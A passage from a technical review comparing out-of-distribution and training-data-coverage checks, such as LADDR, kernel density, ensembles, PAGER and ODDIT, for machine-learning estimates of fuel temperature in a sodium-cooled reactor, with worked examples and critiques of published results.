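Shorthill and colleagues trained a network on 125 simulated accidents and tested it on three sets, each with 255 accidents and 510,000 time steps. One set resembled the training data, one reached hotter fuel temperatures and one stayed colder. They set the interpolation lengths by hand at 20 kg/s for flow and 20 °C for each temperature, with N = 3 and the cut-off again at 0.5. This time they counted every time step, which removes the doubt about how the points were chosen.

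| Test set | Wrong before filtering | Share accepted | Peril | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 16% | 75% | 0 | 10.8% |
| Hotter | 21% | 32% | 0 | 68.4% |
| Colder | 24% | 41% | 0 | 46.0% |

The monitor accepted no wrong predictions out of more than 1.5 million. However, the figures for the hotter set need correcting, because one table in the report lists 108,590 wrong predictions before filtering, while another lists none and counts every rejected prediction as correct. If the 108,590 figure is right, degradation is about 60%. The figures for the colder set conflict in a similar way, since a third table shows a perfect score for the unfiltered network.

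A peril of zero is less impressive because the full score includes the predicted fuel temperature as well as the inputs. Shorthill and colleagues give an example with a plenum temperature of 520 °C and a flow of 350 kg/s. The inputs alone score between 0.75 and 1 because many training samples are nearby. If the network then predicts a fuel temperature of 690 °C, the full score is 0, because no training sample with similar inputs has a fuel temperature near that. The input is in-distribution, and the score is 0 only because the prediction disagrees with the training data.

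The settings also make it hard for a wrong prediction to be accepted. For the average of three scores to reach 0.5, at least one sample must score 0.5 or more, and at a length of 20 °C this requires a stored fuel temperature within about 4.3 °C of the estimate. That sample's flow and plenum temperature must be just as close to the current readings. The estimate can then be wrong by more than 10 °C only if the true temperature differs from the stored one by more than 5.7 °C even though the two plant states look almost the same. This will rarely happen in smooth simulated data, whichever network makes the estimate.

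When Shorthill and colleagues used a search to choose the lengths instead, it found lengths of about 27 for flow and 23 for plenum temperature that gave zero peril on the training data. But the same lengths let some wrong predictions through on the similar test set. The report puts the peril at 2% and the number of accepted errors at about 500, though 500 would be nearer 0.1% of the whole test set. They conclude that people should choose the lengths on engineering grounds and leave a margin, even if that means rejecting more predictions.

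Another test added sensor drift to one simulated accident. The plenum thermometer's reading rose by an extra 0.1 °C every second and was 20 °C off by the end. This made 1,310 of about 2,000 estimates wrong, and the monitor rejected them all, along with 376 of the 691 correct ones. The result applies to a sensor that fails within minutes, but real calibration drift can take months. With these settings, the monitor would tolerate a thermometer about 4 °C off if the other values matched.

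### Treating the score as a probability

DARE multiplies the averaged score by the model's accuracy on its training data and calls the result the "instantaneous success rate", the probability that the model gets one particular prediction right. This is a stronger claim than relative reliability, and it is not justified, because the score depends on the interpolation length, a setting that does not change the chance that the prediction is correct. For example, if an estimate lies 2 °C from the stored temperature of the nearest sample and matches it in everything else, that sample gives a score of 0.72 with an interpolation length of 20 °C, but 0.28 with a length of 5 °C, which Shorthill and colleagues also tried.

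The counts show the same problem. A prediction with a success probability below 0.5 should be wrong more often than right. In the colder set, the monitor rejected 300,024 predictions for scoring below 0.5, and 60% of them were correct. (Shorthill and colleagues set the training accuracy to 1 for this test, so the score was the averaged closeness alone.)

They then tried to turn the success rate into a conventional reliability figure for repeated use. If each prediction has a 5% chance of failing, their formula gives only a 0.7% chance of getting through 100 predictions without a failure. They distrust this result, partly because software does not wear out, and prefer a constant figure of 0.95. But the chance of avoiding failure falls even without wear, because anyone who takes a 5% risk 100 times will probably fail at least once. The real weaknesses are that the 5% is derived from a distance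 from the training data, and that the formula treats successive readings as independent risks, when a network that is wrong at one moment will usually still be wrong a tenth of a second later.

Shorthill and colleagues are more cautious about the method as a whole. They say DARE would be a poor fit for physics-informed models, which learn from physical equations as well as data and may be accurate well beyond their training samples. They also ask whether the monitor should accept a correct answer when the data behind it are wrong, a question the results leave open.

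### Other versions

The 2024 article *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation*, in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, probably presents the same method. Its references include the comparison of GOTHIC with EBR-II and the same studies on choosing a curve's width that Shorthill and colleagues name.

In *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions*, Manavi, Chen and Paglioni (2024) propose including each variable's variance in the distance, and testing the score on models that predict categories as well as models that predict quantities. Engineers would then not have to choose a width for every variable, but the resulting widths could be poor. Variance measures how much a variable moved in the training data, whereas the right width depends on how much the fuel temperature changes when that variable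 does. A flow that varied widely in training would get a large width even if a small change in it had a large effect on the fuel temperature.

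## Other checks of training-data coverage, and how far each depends on the model

Unlike LADDR, some checks use only the inputs, not the model's output, while others need access to the model or require retraining it. All of them are meant to identify training-data coverage, the part of the operating space that the training data represent well enough to support predictions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based landing, notes that some monitors compare incoming inputs with the training data. Others detect unusual values in the model's intermediate features, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.

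### What a model-agnostic check gains and gives up

A model-agnostic check does not look inside the model, so a plant could run the same check on a neural network from one vendor and a random forest from another without either vendor disclosing how its model works. If the vendor retrains the network on the same data, the stored samples and all scores that depend only on the inputs stay the same. But the plant needs the training data, which a vendor may be as reluctant to share as the model's weights.

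A check that uses the model's internals may stop working well after the model is updated. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 OOD detection methods on 56 image classifiers with the same architecture but different training. A classifier's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well the methods detected unfamiliar ones. Networks that estimate temperatures may behave differently, but a plant that installs a more accurate network could not assume that OOD detection would work as well as before.

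A model-agnostic check cannot show where a particular model is weak. Suppose two vendors train networks on the same accidents, and at 84.5% flow one network is off by 2 °C and the other by 15 °C. A check that uses only the flow and the plenum temperature gives both networks the same score. LADDR can score them differently only because it also uses each network's estimate.

### Checks on the inputs alone

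The simplest check stores the lowest and highest training value of each input and rejects anything outside those limits. As with the stuck thermometer, it misses impossible combinations of readings. In steady operation the coolant carries away all the heat that the core produces, so its temperature rise across the core depends on the power and the flow. For an invented reactor with a rise of 100 °C at nominal power and flow:

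temperature rise = 100 °C × power / flow

Power and flow are fractions of their nominal values. If the training data cover steady states with both between 50% and 100%, the rise ranges from 50 °C (half power, full flow) to 200 °C (full power, half flow). If the sensors then report full power, half flow and a rise of 100 °C, the range check accepts the readings, although the flow and the rise account for only half of the heat.

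The problem grows with the number of inputs, because a larger share of the space within the limits is empty. Training data that filled a ball would take up 52% of the box around it with three inputs, but only 0.03% with twelve, the number of measured quantities in Wang and colleagues' network.

A convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points, fits the data more tightly, like a rubber band around pins on a board. It excludes the reading above, because every training state with full power and half flow has a rise of 200 °C. However, the hull also contains the average of any two training states. Averaging the two extreme states gives 75% power, 75% flow and a rise of 125 °C, where the formula gives 100 °C. A hull check would accept that reading even though it implies a quarter more heat than the core produces. *A General Approach for Determining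 Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that, in general, a hull can include large regions with no training data.

Nearest-neighbour checks avoid this by requiring a training sample close to every accepted input. The same paper objects that there is no unique way to measure the distance between two points, or from a point to a whole data set, and both problems apply to LADDR.

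The paper prefers kernel density estimation, which places a small bump K on each of the N training samples and averages the bumps:

density(x) = (1/N) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

An input has a high density when many training samples lie around it. One odd training sample adds little to the density, whereas a nearest-neighbour check would accept any input close to that sample. However, density also reflects how often a state occurs in the training data. All the accidents in the loss-of-flow problem begin from the same steady state, so the density is highest there and lower in the later stages, where an operator most needs the estimate.

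A density check needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can depend on the model. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions* (2024) applies kernel density to models of 33 materials properties. It sets one cut-off by comparing the model's errors with those of a naive model, and where the learned model does worse, the inputs are treated as outside the domain. The densities stay the same after a model update, but a cut-off chosen this way has to be set again. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) also uses the model's errors, but to judge the check. It sorts test points by their score and plots the errors, which should rise along the plot if the score works well.

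Some evidence suggests that density can substitute for a check on the model itself. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reviews a density measure that correlated with the errors of models of atomic forces. The measure also closely matched the disagreement within a committee of models trained on different parts of the data. The review describes another approach that takes its features from inside a trained network. Such a check reflects how the model represents its inputs, but it is no longer model-agnostic.

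### Using disagreement between versions of the model

Wang and colleagues wanted a check that depends on the model, so their data coverage assessment uses epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of data or knowledge. Many different sets of weights can fit the same training data. Networks with those weights should produce similar outputs where the data constrain them and different outputs elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs indicates how well the data cover an input.

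They obtained the different versions in three ways:

- **Monte Carlo dropout** switches off a random tenth of the network's neurons and runs it, then repeats this with other neurons. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 runs.
- **Langevin sampling** adds random noise to each training step, so that the weights keep moving among good fits instead of settling on one. They stored 1,000 sets of weights for their simpler network and 400 for a later one.
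- **Deep ensembles** consist of separate networks trained from different random starting weights. They used ten.

If version m estimates the temperature as μₘ and the average over all M versions is μ̄, the spread is:

σ = √[(1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄²]

For example, if five versions estimate 639, 640, 641, 642 and 643 °C, σ is 1.4 °C. If they estimate 640, 655, 670, 690 and 720 °C, σ is 28 °C. With a threshold of 5 °C, the monitor would accept the average of the first set and reject that of the second.

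A large spread does not prove that the input is OOD. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, list five sources of uncertainty: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable model and randomness in training. They say engineers can usually quantify these only together. They have also found that different methods give different uncertainty bands on nuclear simulation data.

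The method depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues describe the uncertainty step as a form of retraining, which a plant could not do with a vendor's sealed network. Dropout is easier if the developers already used it in training, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can considerably underestimate the uncertainty.

### What counts as covered

To score the check, Wang and colleagues needed to know which inputs the training data covered. They could not use the final pump speed, because accidents with different final speeds begin in the same way. Instead, they counted an input as covered if the network's error on it was below a threshold. The experiments therefore test whether the spread predicts the error, which is closer to what an operator wants to know but is not quite a test of coverage.

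In the first case study, the error threshold was the value that 99% of the training errors fell below, and the spread threshold was the same percentile of the training σ values. The table gives the counts for the three test sets, where "accurate" means that the error was below its threshold.

| Test set | Method | Accurate, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Accurate, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
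| Pump 2 responds as in training | Dropout | 2,584 | 79 | 5 | 0 |
| | Langevin | 2,493 | 104 | 14 | 57 |
| Pump 2 responds more weakly | Dropout | 1,426 | 40 | 94 | 2,442 |
| | Langevin | 768 | 42 | 33 | 3,159 |
| Pump 1 stops, pump 2 does not respond | Dropout | 88 | 6 | 98 | 3,809 |
| | Langevin | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3,987 |
| All | Dropout | 4,098 | 125 | 197 | 6,251 |
| | Langevin | 3,264 | 150 | 54 | 7,203 |

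Overall, both methods rejected 98% of the wrong predictions. In the terms used for LADDR, dropout had a peril of 3.0% and a degradation of 4.6%, and Langevin sampling had 4.4% and 1.6%. But nearly all the rejected errors came from the two unfamiliar sets. On accidents like those in training, dropout rejected none of the 79 wrong predictions and Langevin sampling rejected 57 of 161. Wang and colleagues point out that the errors dropout missed were all below 5 °C, which may be acceptable. Although both checks are built on the model's own uncertainty, they mostly failed to find its weak spots among familiar inputs.

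Some predictions in the set in which pump 1 stops were right by accident. With dropout, 186 of the 4,001 estimates were accurate, and the monitor rejected 98 of them. Wang and colleagues examined accurate estimates with a large spread and found that the predicted temperatures did not follow the simulated trend. They argue that the inputs behind these estimates should count as uncovered. Under their own definition, though, these inputs are covered, so rejecting them lowers the check's score.

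The dropout spread can help to rank predictions, but its value in degrees is not an estimate of the error. On the familiar accidents, most errors were below 5 °C even where the spread was about 13.5 °C.

### Tuning the thresholds

The second case study used a recurrent network, which takes a sequence of readings (here ten time steps) instead of a single one. Wang and colleagues trained it on 54 accidents and tested it on 14, in which pump 1 generally slowed down further or pump 2 compensated less. The accidents also varied in four quantities instead of two.

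Thresholds from the training data worked less well this time. The table shows the results for the best method, an ensemble whose networks also estimate the noise in the data.

| Error threshold | Spread threshold | Accurate, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Accurate, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of training errors | 99% of training spreads | 2,990 | 978 | 459 | 7,151 |
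| 1.5 °C | 99% of training spreads | 3,968 | 0 | 1,805 | 5,805 |
| 1.5 °C | Best within the training range | 4,219 | 0 | 1,554 | 5,805 |
| 1.5 °C | Best without that limit | 5,687 | 3 | 86 | 5,802 |

The monitor accepted the same 3,968 predictions in the first two rows. Wang and colleagues say that optimising the error threshold effectively reduced the number of wrong predictions accepted, but that number fell by 978 only because the looser threshold counted fewer predictions as wrong. The result is still good in absolute terms, since every accepted estimate was within about 1.5 °C of the simulation, but the monitor also rejected 31% of the accurate ones.

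They then chose the spread threshold with a cost rule:

C = c_FP × N_FP + c_FN × N_FN

N_FP is the number of wrong predictions accepted, and N_FN is the number of accurate predictions rejected. The two weights set how much each kind of mistake counts, and Wang and colleagues mostly used 3 and 1. For the ensemble in the table, the rule set the threshold well above any spread seen in training, and the weighted count of mistakes fell from 1,554 to 95.

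The choice of weights matters more for the simpler ensemble, which estimates only the temperature. The rule counts an accepted error as three times as bad as a needless rejection. The ensemble's best threshold within the training range accepted 13 wrong predictions and rejected 1,374 accurate ones, for a weighted total of 1,413. A higher threshold accepted 163 wrong predictions and rejected 68 accurate ones, for a total of 557, so the rule selected it. That choice is hard to justify for a reactor. If an accepted error counted as nine times as bad as a needless rejection, the stricter threshold would have had the lower total.

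The tuned results are probably optimistic too, because Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds and scored the check on the same 14 accidents. They urge caution about thresholds far above the training range. A plant would also need simulations of unfamiliar accidents to tune such a threshold, and it could simply add those to the training data.

### PAGER: a second signal beside uncertainty

In *PAGER*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023) argue that uncertainty alone is not enough to find a regression model's errors. One of their test functions is y = x², except between 2.25 and 3.01, where y drops by 20. For unsampled inputs between 2.2 and 2.7, the network's uncertainty was low even though its estimates differed significantly from the true function. The versions of a network can all predict the same smooth curve across a gap in the training data and all be wrong there.

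PAGER therefore adds a score for how well the prediction fits the known data. It requires a special kind of training called anchoring, in which the network receives each input as a training sample (the anchor) plus the difference between the input and that sample. For example, if the plenum temperature is 520 °C and the anchor is 500 °C, the network receives the pair (500, +20). Repeating the prediction for the same input with many anchors gives a range of answers, and PAGER uses their spread as the measure of uncertainty.

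The extra score reverses the roles. The new input becomes the anchor, and the network has to predict the output of a training sample, here from the pair (520, −20). The correct answer is already in the training data, so PAGER can measure the error without knowing the true output for the new input. It repeats this for perhaps 100 training samples and takes the largest error as the "non-conformity" score. (A slower version measures how far the new input would have to move for the network to get the training samples right.)

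PAGER divides both scores into low, moderate and high, and combines them into four levels of risk:

| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In-distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues tested PAGER on four one-input functions, counting how many of the predictions in the two safest groups were among the worst fifth. Uncertainty alone gave 6.0%, 5.4%, 14.5% and 11.8%. Adding the non-conformity score reduced these to 5.6%, 0%, 11.6% and 2.4%, but on the last function it also put slightly more harmless predictions in the riskier groups (6.7%, against 6.0% with uncertainty alone). They also ran tests with up to 32,000 inputs and report that PAGER's groups matched the true risk better than those of competing methods.

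PAGER's method of grouping scores is a problem for use in a plant. In the published tests, the lowest quarter of scores in a batch counts as low and the highest quarter as high, so some scores would count as high even if every reading were familiar, and some would count as low even if the whole batch came from an accident far outside the training data. Thiagarajan and colleagues assume that a batch contains both kinds of data, and say that users can change the thresholds. A run-time monitor would need thresholds fixed from earlier data, which the tests did not evaluate.

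Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) is beginning to use PAGER in large physics simulations in which a learned model replaces some of the detailed calculations. If PAGER flags a time step, the simulation runs the original physics code for that step. This is an easier setting than a reactor, because a simulation can pause until the slower calculation finishes.

### Models with memory

A model with memory uses earlier readings as well as the current one, so an unusual history can make its input OOD even if the latest readings are ordinary. The ensemble spread can be used unchanged with such models, as in the second case study, but a distance-based check needs a way to compare two histories.

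Dynamic time warping is one way. It lines up two series by letting either of them pause while the other moves on, and looks for the alignment with the smallest total difference. For series a and b, it fills in a table step by step:

D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

Suppose the flow in one accident is 100, 100, 80, 60 and 60% of nominal at successive moments, and in another it is 100, 80, 60, 60 and 60%. Comparing them moment by moment gives a total difference of 40 percentage points. The warped distance is 0, because the flow falls in the same way in both accidents, but one step earlier in the second. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Gurgen and Dinh that measured the warped distance from each test accident to the closest training accident and found that the prediction error grew with this distance.

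Ignoring small shifts in timing is useful, but unlimited warping can hide differences that matter. In the set where pump 1 stops, the slowdown takes one second in one accident and 452 seconds in another. With unlimited warping, the two would look almost the same on pump speed alone, though the fuel may heat up very differently. Engineers can limit how far the warping stretches a series. They also have to decide what to compare during an accident, when only its first part has been recorded.

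*Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025), from Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, presents ODDIT, a system that forecasts a vessel's motion and then checks whether the forecast looks normal. A recurrent network uses the last 60 seconds of motion to forecast the next 60. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the forecast and then tries to rebuild it. Because the autoencoder learned only from normal voyages, it should rebuild unusual motion badly. ODDIT raises an alarm if the rebuilding error exceeds the training average by more than three standard deviations.

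ODDIT was tested on five simulated vessels, and its false alarms were measured at the threshold that detects 95% of the OOD states. With noisy position sensors, it raised false alarms on 8% to 17% of normal states for a large cargo ship, the Mariner, and on 1% to 6% for three smaller craft. Extreme rudder movements were harder to detect. In zigzags with a normal rudder angle of 30°, the false-alarm rate for the Mariner was 35%, probably because sharp normal turns resemble the fault. A stronger ocean current was easy to detect because it disturbs several motions at once, and the false-alarm rate was below 0.3%.

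ODDIT beat two simpler checks in most comparisons, but that result is hard to interpret. One check uses the root-mean-square difference between the forecast and actual states, and the other uses the Euclidean distance between them. According to the printed formulas, the distance is the root-mean-square difference multiplied by a constant, so the two checks should make identical decisions if their thresholds are set in the same way. Their published results differ greatly, so at least one check must work differently from its description.

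The successor, ODiSAR, combines the rebuilding error with Monte Carlo dropout. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, tested it on a simulated ferry and a simulated office robot. On the ferry data it detected 95% of the OOD cases with about 5% false alarms. They conclude that uncertainty is useful but insufficient by itself. The clearest evidence for this comes from the robot, where ODiSAR flagged 51% of forecasts as OOD based on the rebuilding error, and every flagged forecast had low uncertainty. By contrast, most of the forecasts flagged for the ferry were also uncertain.

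Both systems mainly detect abnormal behaviour, because their training data contain only normal operation. The fuel-temperature network, however, was trained on accidents, and an autoencoder trained on the same accidents should accept similar ones. Forecasting cannot give early warning of a sensor fault before it begins, and a forecaster trained only on normal motion may wrongly predict a return to normal once the fault appears.

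All these results come from simulations. Isaku and colleagues tried to collect OOD data from a real robot for ODiSAR, but found it difficult and potentially unsafe to introduce faults on purpose. Doing so in a reactor would be far harder.

### The checks compared

| Method | What it needs | Cost at run time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits | Lowest and highest training value of each input | Two comparisons per input | Impossible combinations and gaps in the data |
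| Convex hull | Training inputs | A small optimisation problem, harder with many inputs | Empty regions inside the hull |
| Nearest neighbours | Training inputs and a distance measure | A search through the stored samples | Model errors close to the training data |
| Kernel density | Training inputs, a bump width and a cut-off | A sum over the stored samples | Model errors where data are dense |
| LADDR | Training inputs and outputs, and the model's estimate | A search through the stored samples | Errors that the model shares with the stored data |
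| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout, and access to its neurons | Many runs of the network (10,000 in Wang and colleagues' test) | Errors on which the runs agree |
| Langevin sampling | Retraining, and storage for many sets of weights | 400 to 1,000 runs in the same tests | Errors on which the stored versions agree |
| Deep ensemble | Several separately trained networks | About ten runs | Errors that all the networks share |
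| PAGER | A network trained with anchors, and training inputs and outputs | One run per anchor, plus about 100 for the non-conformity score | Errors with low scores on both signals |
| Dynamic time warping | Complete training histories | A comparison with every stored history | Differences in speed, if the series can stretch freely |
| Forecast and autoencoder (ODDIT) | Two extra networks trained on normal histories | One forecast and one reconstruction | Faults after which the forecast still looks normal |

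## When closeness to the training data does and does not mean a small error

An operator who relies on an OOD check is reasoning from closeness to accuracy: the plant is in a state like the training data, so the model's error should be small. The inference needs five premises:

1. The training data are correct.
2. The model reproduces them.
3. The true relation and the model both change little between nearby points.
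4. The chosen distance reflects the differences that matter physically.
5. The measured inputs determine the quantity that the model predicts.

An inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let x be the present input, f(x) the network's estimate and g(x) the true fuel temperature. The nearest training sample has inputs x₀ and a stored temperature y₀. Going from f(x) to g(x) by way of that sample takes four steps, and the error cannot exceed their sum:

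|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − y₀| + |y₀ − g(x₀)| + |g(x₀) − g(x)|

The two middle terms are the network's error on the training sample and the error in the stored temperature. The outer two depend on the distance D between x and x₀. If the estimate changes by at most a degrees per unit of distance, and the true temperature by at most b degrees, then:

error ≤ (a + b) D + training error + data error

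Suppose a and b are both 10 °C per unit, the network misses the stored temperature by 2 °C, and the stored temperature is wrong by 3 °C. The error is then at most 9 °C at a distance of 0.2, which is within the 10 °C tolerance of the loss-of-flow problem, but it can still be as much as 5 °C at a distance of zero. A badly chosen distance measure can make a and b very large, and if the inputs do not determine the temperature, g(x) has no single value.

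A distance check on the inputs measures only D. Engineers have to establish everything else before the model goes into service.

### Wrong data and poor fits

Agreement with measurements is the best support for the training data, but the comparison with EBR-II reported none for fuel temperature. If the simulator overstated how well the fuel conducts heat, it could put the centreline temperature 15 °C too low in every run, and the network would learn the low values. Its test score would still be excellent because the test data come from the same simulator, and an OOD check would accept its estimates because the inputs resemble the training data.

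Wu and colleagues give the real example of a fuel code that cannot fully reproduce the burst of fission gas released in a power transient because its physics is incomplete. They list five sources of uncertainty in physics-based simulation: the input parameters, the experimental data, the numerical approximation, the physical model, and the use of a fast learned model in place of the full simulation. Closeness to the training data is relevant only to the last of these. Engineers can estimate the others separately and subtract them from the tolerance. If the simulator may be wrong by up to 6 °C, a network that must come within 10 °C of the truth has to come within 4 °C of the simulator.

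Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, trained a small network to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. Trained with correct labels, it classified 97% of the test data correctly. When they replaced all the training labels with wrong ones, the network still matched 96% to 98% of those labels, but its test accuracy fell to between 3% and 4%. Because there are only two classes, it had in effect learned to give the opposite answer. Where the measurements were intact, an OOD check would not have detected the problem.

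The PaTAS system is designed to account for such problems. It runs alongside a network and gives each input, weight and output three numbers that add up to 1, for trust, distrust and uncertainty. In the tumour experiment its trust fell to zero, but only because the experimenters had supplied the information that the labels were bad. In a test on handwritten digits without that information, making 10% of the training labels wrong lowered test accuracy from 97.9% to 94.7% and trust in the network from 0.998 to 0.682. Trust stayed at about 0.68 when 30% or 50% of the labels were wrong, so it showed that something was wrong but not how much.

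PaTAS assigns lower trust when training keeps making large corrections to the weights, which happens when labels contradict one another. A simulator whose temperatures are all 15 °C too low produces consistent data, so PaTAS would probably miss the error.

Engineers can more easily check whether the model reproduces its training data, since they have the stored answer for every sample. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training sets usually contain samples the classifier gets wrong, even though researchers treat the whole set as in-distribution. Good models also make errors on new in-distribution data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, at close to 91%, which means that even the best model misclassifies about one test image in eleven.

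One partial fix is to build the monitor only from training samples that the model gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) report in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this produced better monitors in their experiments. For the hypothetical network that fails between 84% and 85% flow, an engineer would delete the 80 badly fitted samples from the stored data. However, an input close to any of the 20 correct samples left in that band, or to those on either side of it, would still pass. Checking the errors of all the neighbours, as the local-fit principle requires, handles this case better.

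### Sudden changes between nearby points

Many physical relations are smooth enough for nearby samples to be useful for prediction. Wu and colleagues say that most computer models respond continuously and smoothly to their inputs. They describe Gaussian processes, a kind of learned model that relies on this smoothness by treating nearby points as correlated.

An input close to the training data can still produce a large error if the coolant starts to boil. Suppose the training data for a sodium-cooled reactor stop at 40% flow, where the sodium in the hottest channel is just below its boiling point, and the flow then falls to 39%. The sodium begins to boil, vapour displaces liquid in the channel, and the fuel loses much of its cooling. The fuel temperature may rise by hundreds of degrees, while a network trained only on liquid sodium would follow the earlier trend and predict a rise of only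 a few degrees.

Engineers can guard against this by setting a minimum margin to boiling and rejecting any estimate below it, however close the training samples are. They can also run more simulations on both sides of the boundary and train a separate network for each regime. These measures require somebody to know that the boundary exists, because a distance calculated from samples on one side contains no information about a jump on the other.

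The network's output can also change abruptly between training samples, even where the physics is smooth. An attacker can exploit this by altering inputs so that they stay close to normal data but cause a large error. Ferreira and colleagues expect general-purpose monitors to miss such inputs.

### Evidence that errors grow where training data are sparse

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) support the argument with a theorem and experiments in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*. They consider networks in which each unit is either off or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. Each pattern of active units corresponds to a region of the input space where the network is a single linear function. Two regions count as close if their patterns differ in only a few units.

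Most new inputs fall in regions that contain no training samples, so the error there has to be inferred from neighbouring regions. Ji and colleagues average the training errors, giving close regions more weight, and call the result the smooth error. Let p be the weighted share of training samples around a region and N the total number of samples. With probability above 1 − δ:

expected smooth error ≤ measured smooth error + (1/p) √[ln(2/δ) / (2N)]

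For 50,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.006. The last term is then 0.06 if p is 0.1, and 0.6 if p is 0.01. Since the error cannot exceed 1, the bound soon becomes useless as the data thin out. It also applies to an average over neighbouring regions, not to the error at one input, and more data do not remove the difference between the two. Ji and colleagues call the bound loose and use it to rank inputs.

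The ranking worked well on image classifiers. Rejecting the images with the highest bounds raised accuracy from 70–73% to 90–92% for networks that recognise 100 kinds of object, and from 91–92% to 98–99% for networks that recognise ten. The accuracies after rejection are averages over all cut-offs, including strict ones that reject most of the images.

They also report AUROC, the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen bad case a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their method scored 0.907 and 0.889 on two networks when used to find errors on familiar images with ten kinds of object. A much simpler measure, how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers, scored 0.914 and 0.890. That measure can't be used on a network that outputs a single temperature, because it needs class probabilities.

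A separate model of the data's density did badly on the same task, with 0.520 and 0.577. The good result therefore supports using density in the network's own representation, combined with its training errors, rather than density in general. LADDR measures distance directly between sensor readings, so the good result does not support its method. The poor result does not show that LADDR's distance is useless either, because two or three physical quantities are far easier to compare than thousands of pixels.

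### Distances that measure the wrong thing

Engineers choosing a distance measure for a plant have an advantage over people who work with images, because they know which quantities affect the fuel temperature, but they can still get the scaling wrong. Suppose they include the air temperature in the reactor building. It hardly affects the fuel, but on a hot day it alone puts the plant three units from the nearest training sample. With a cut-off of one unit, the monitor rejects accurate estimates on hot days. If the engineers raise the cut-off to 3.5 to prevent this, the monitor will accept a flow three units from anything in the training data on a mild day.

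Weighting each variable by its effect on the fuel temperature would reduce the air temperature's share to almost nothing. But a variable's effect depends on the state of the plant. The pressure of the gas above the sodium barely matters while the sodium is liquid, but it helps determine the boiling point. A weight estimated from normal operation would therefore be too small when the pressure became important.

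In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much irrelevant variables impair out-of-distribution detection. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they calculated how far the internal features of unfamiliar images lay from those of the training images. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions. The directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

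Features can also lack the relevant information. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a distance in its feature space separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. They conclude that such methods detect unusual features or uncertain labels, not whether an input comes from another distribution. Detecting these is also different from detecting wrong predictions, which their experiments do not test.

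Another mistake is to judge each variable separately. PaTAS includes a conformity score, which compares each pixel with that pixel's values in training. Ouattara and colleagues tested it on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and items of clothing. When the digits were the training data, the score separated the clothing from them perfectly (AUROC 1.000). When the clothing was the training data, the AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than guessing.

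The results differ by direction because digits leave much of the frame empty. When the training data are digits, clothing puts values in places where digits have almost none, so many single pixels look unusual. When the training data are clothing, each pixel of a digit has an ordinary value, and only the combination is new. Range limits miss the stuck thermometer for the same reason. Two distances based on the network's internal features did well in both directions (0.978 and 0.988 for one, 0.994 and 0.973 for the other).

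Ouattara and colleagues propose a test that engineers could run before using such a score. They count the pixels whose values vary little in training, since only those can easily look abnormal. These made up 40% of the pixels for the digits, 18% for the clothing and none for a set of traffic signs, on which the conformity score did little better than guessing. By the same reasoning, checking one sensor at a time would be poorly suited to a plant model trained on a wide range of accidents.

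### Identical readings from different plant states

Ji and colleagues assume that the inputs are enough to predict the correct answer. This assumption can fail for a network that reads only the flow and the plenum temperature, even if the sensors are working correctly.

In the invented reactor, the coolant warms by 100 °C at nominal power and flow. It also warms by 100 °C in steady operation at 60% power and 60% flow, so the plenum is at its usual temperature. If a pump slows at full power and cuts the flow to 60%, the plenum thermometer still gives the usual reading for a short time, because the plenum holds sodium that left the core earlier. The network receives the same flow and temperature readings in both cases, but in the accident the fuel is producing up to two-thirds more heat and its centre is much hotter.

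If the training data contain only steady operation, the network will give the cooler temperature in the accident, even though the distance to the training data is zero. LADDR's comparison of the estimate with stored fuel temperatures does not reveal the error, because the estimate matches the stored temperature. If the data contain both states, the network will tend to learn a value between the two temperatures, which is wrong for both states. Engineers can at least find that problem by searching for training samples with nearly equal inputs and very different outputs.

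Either the reactor's power or the flow's rate of change would distinguish the two states, and Wang and colleagues' simpler network takes both as inputs. No sensor measures the loss of conductivity in ageing fuel, but operators know the fuel's history and could supply it as another input.

### High dimension and the interpolation dispute

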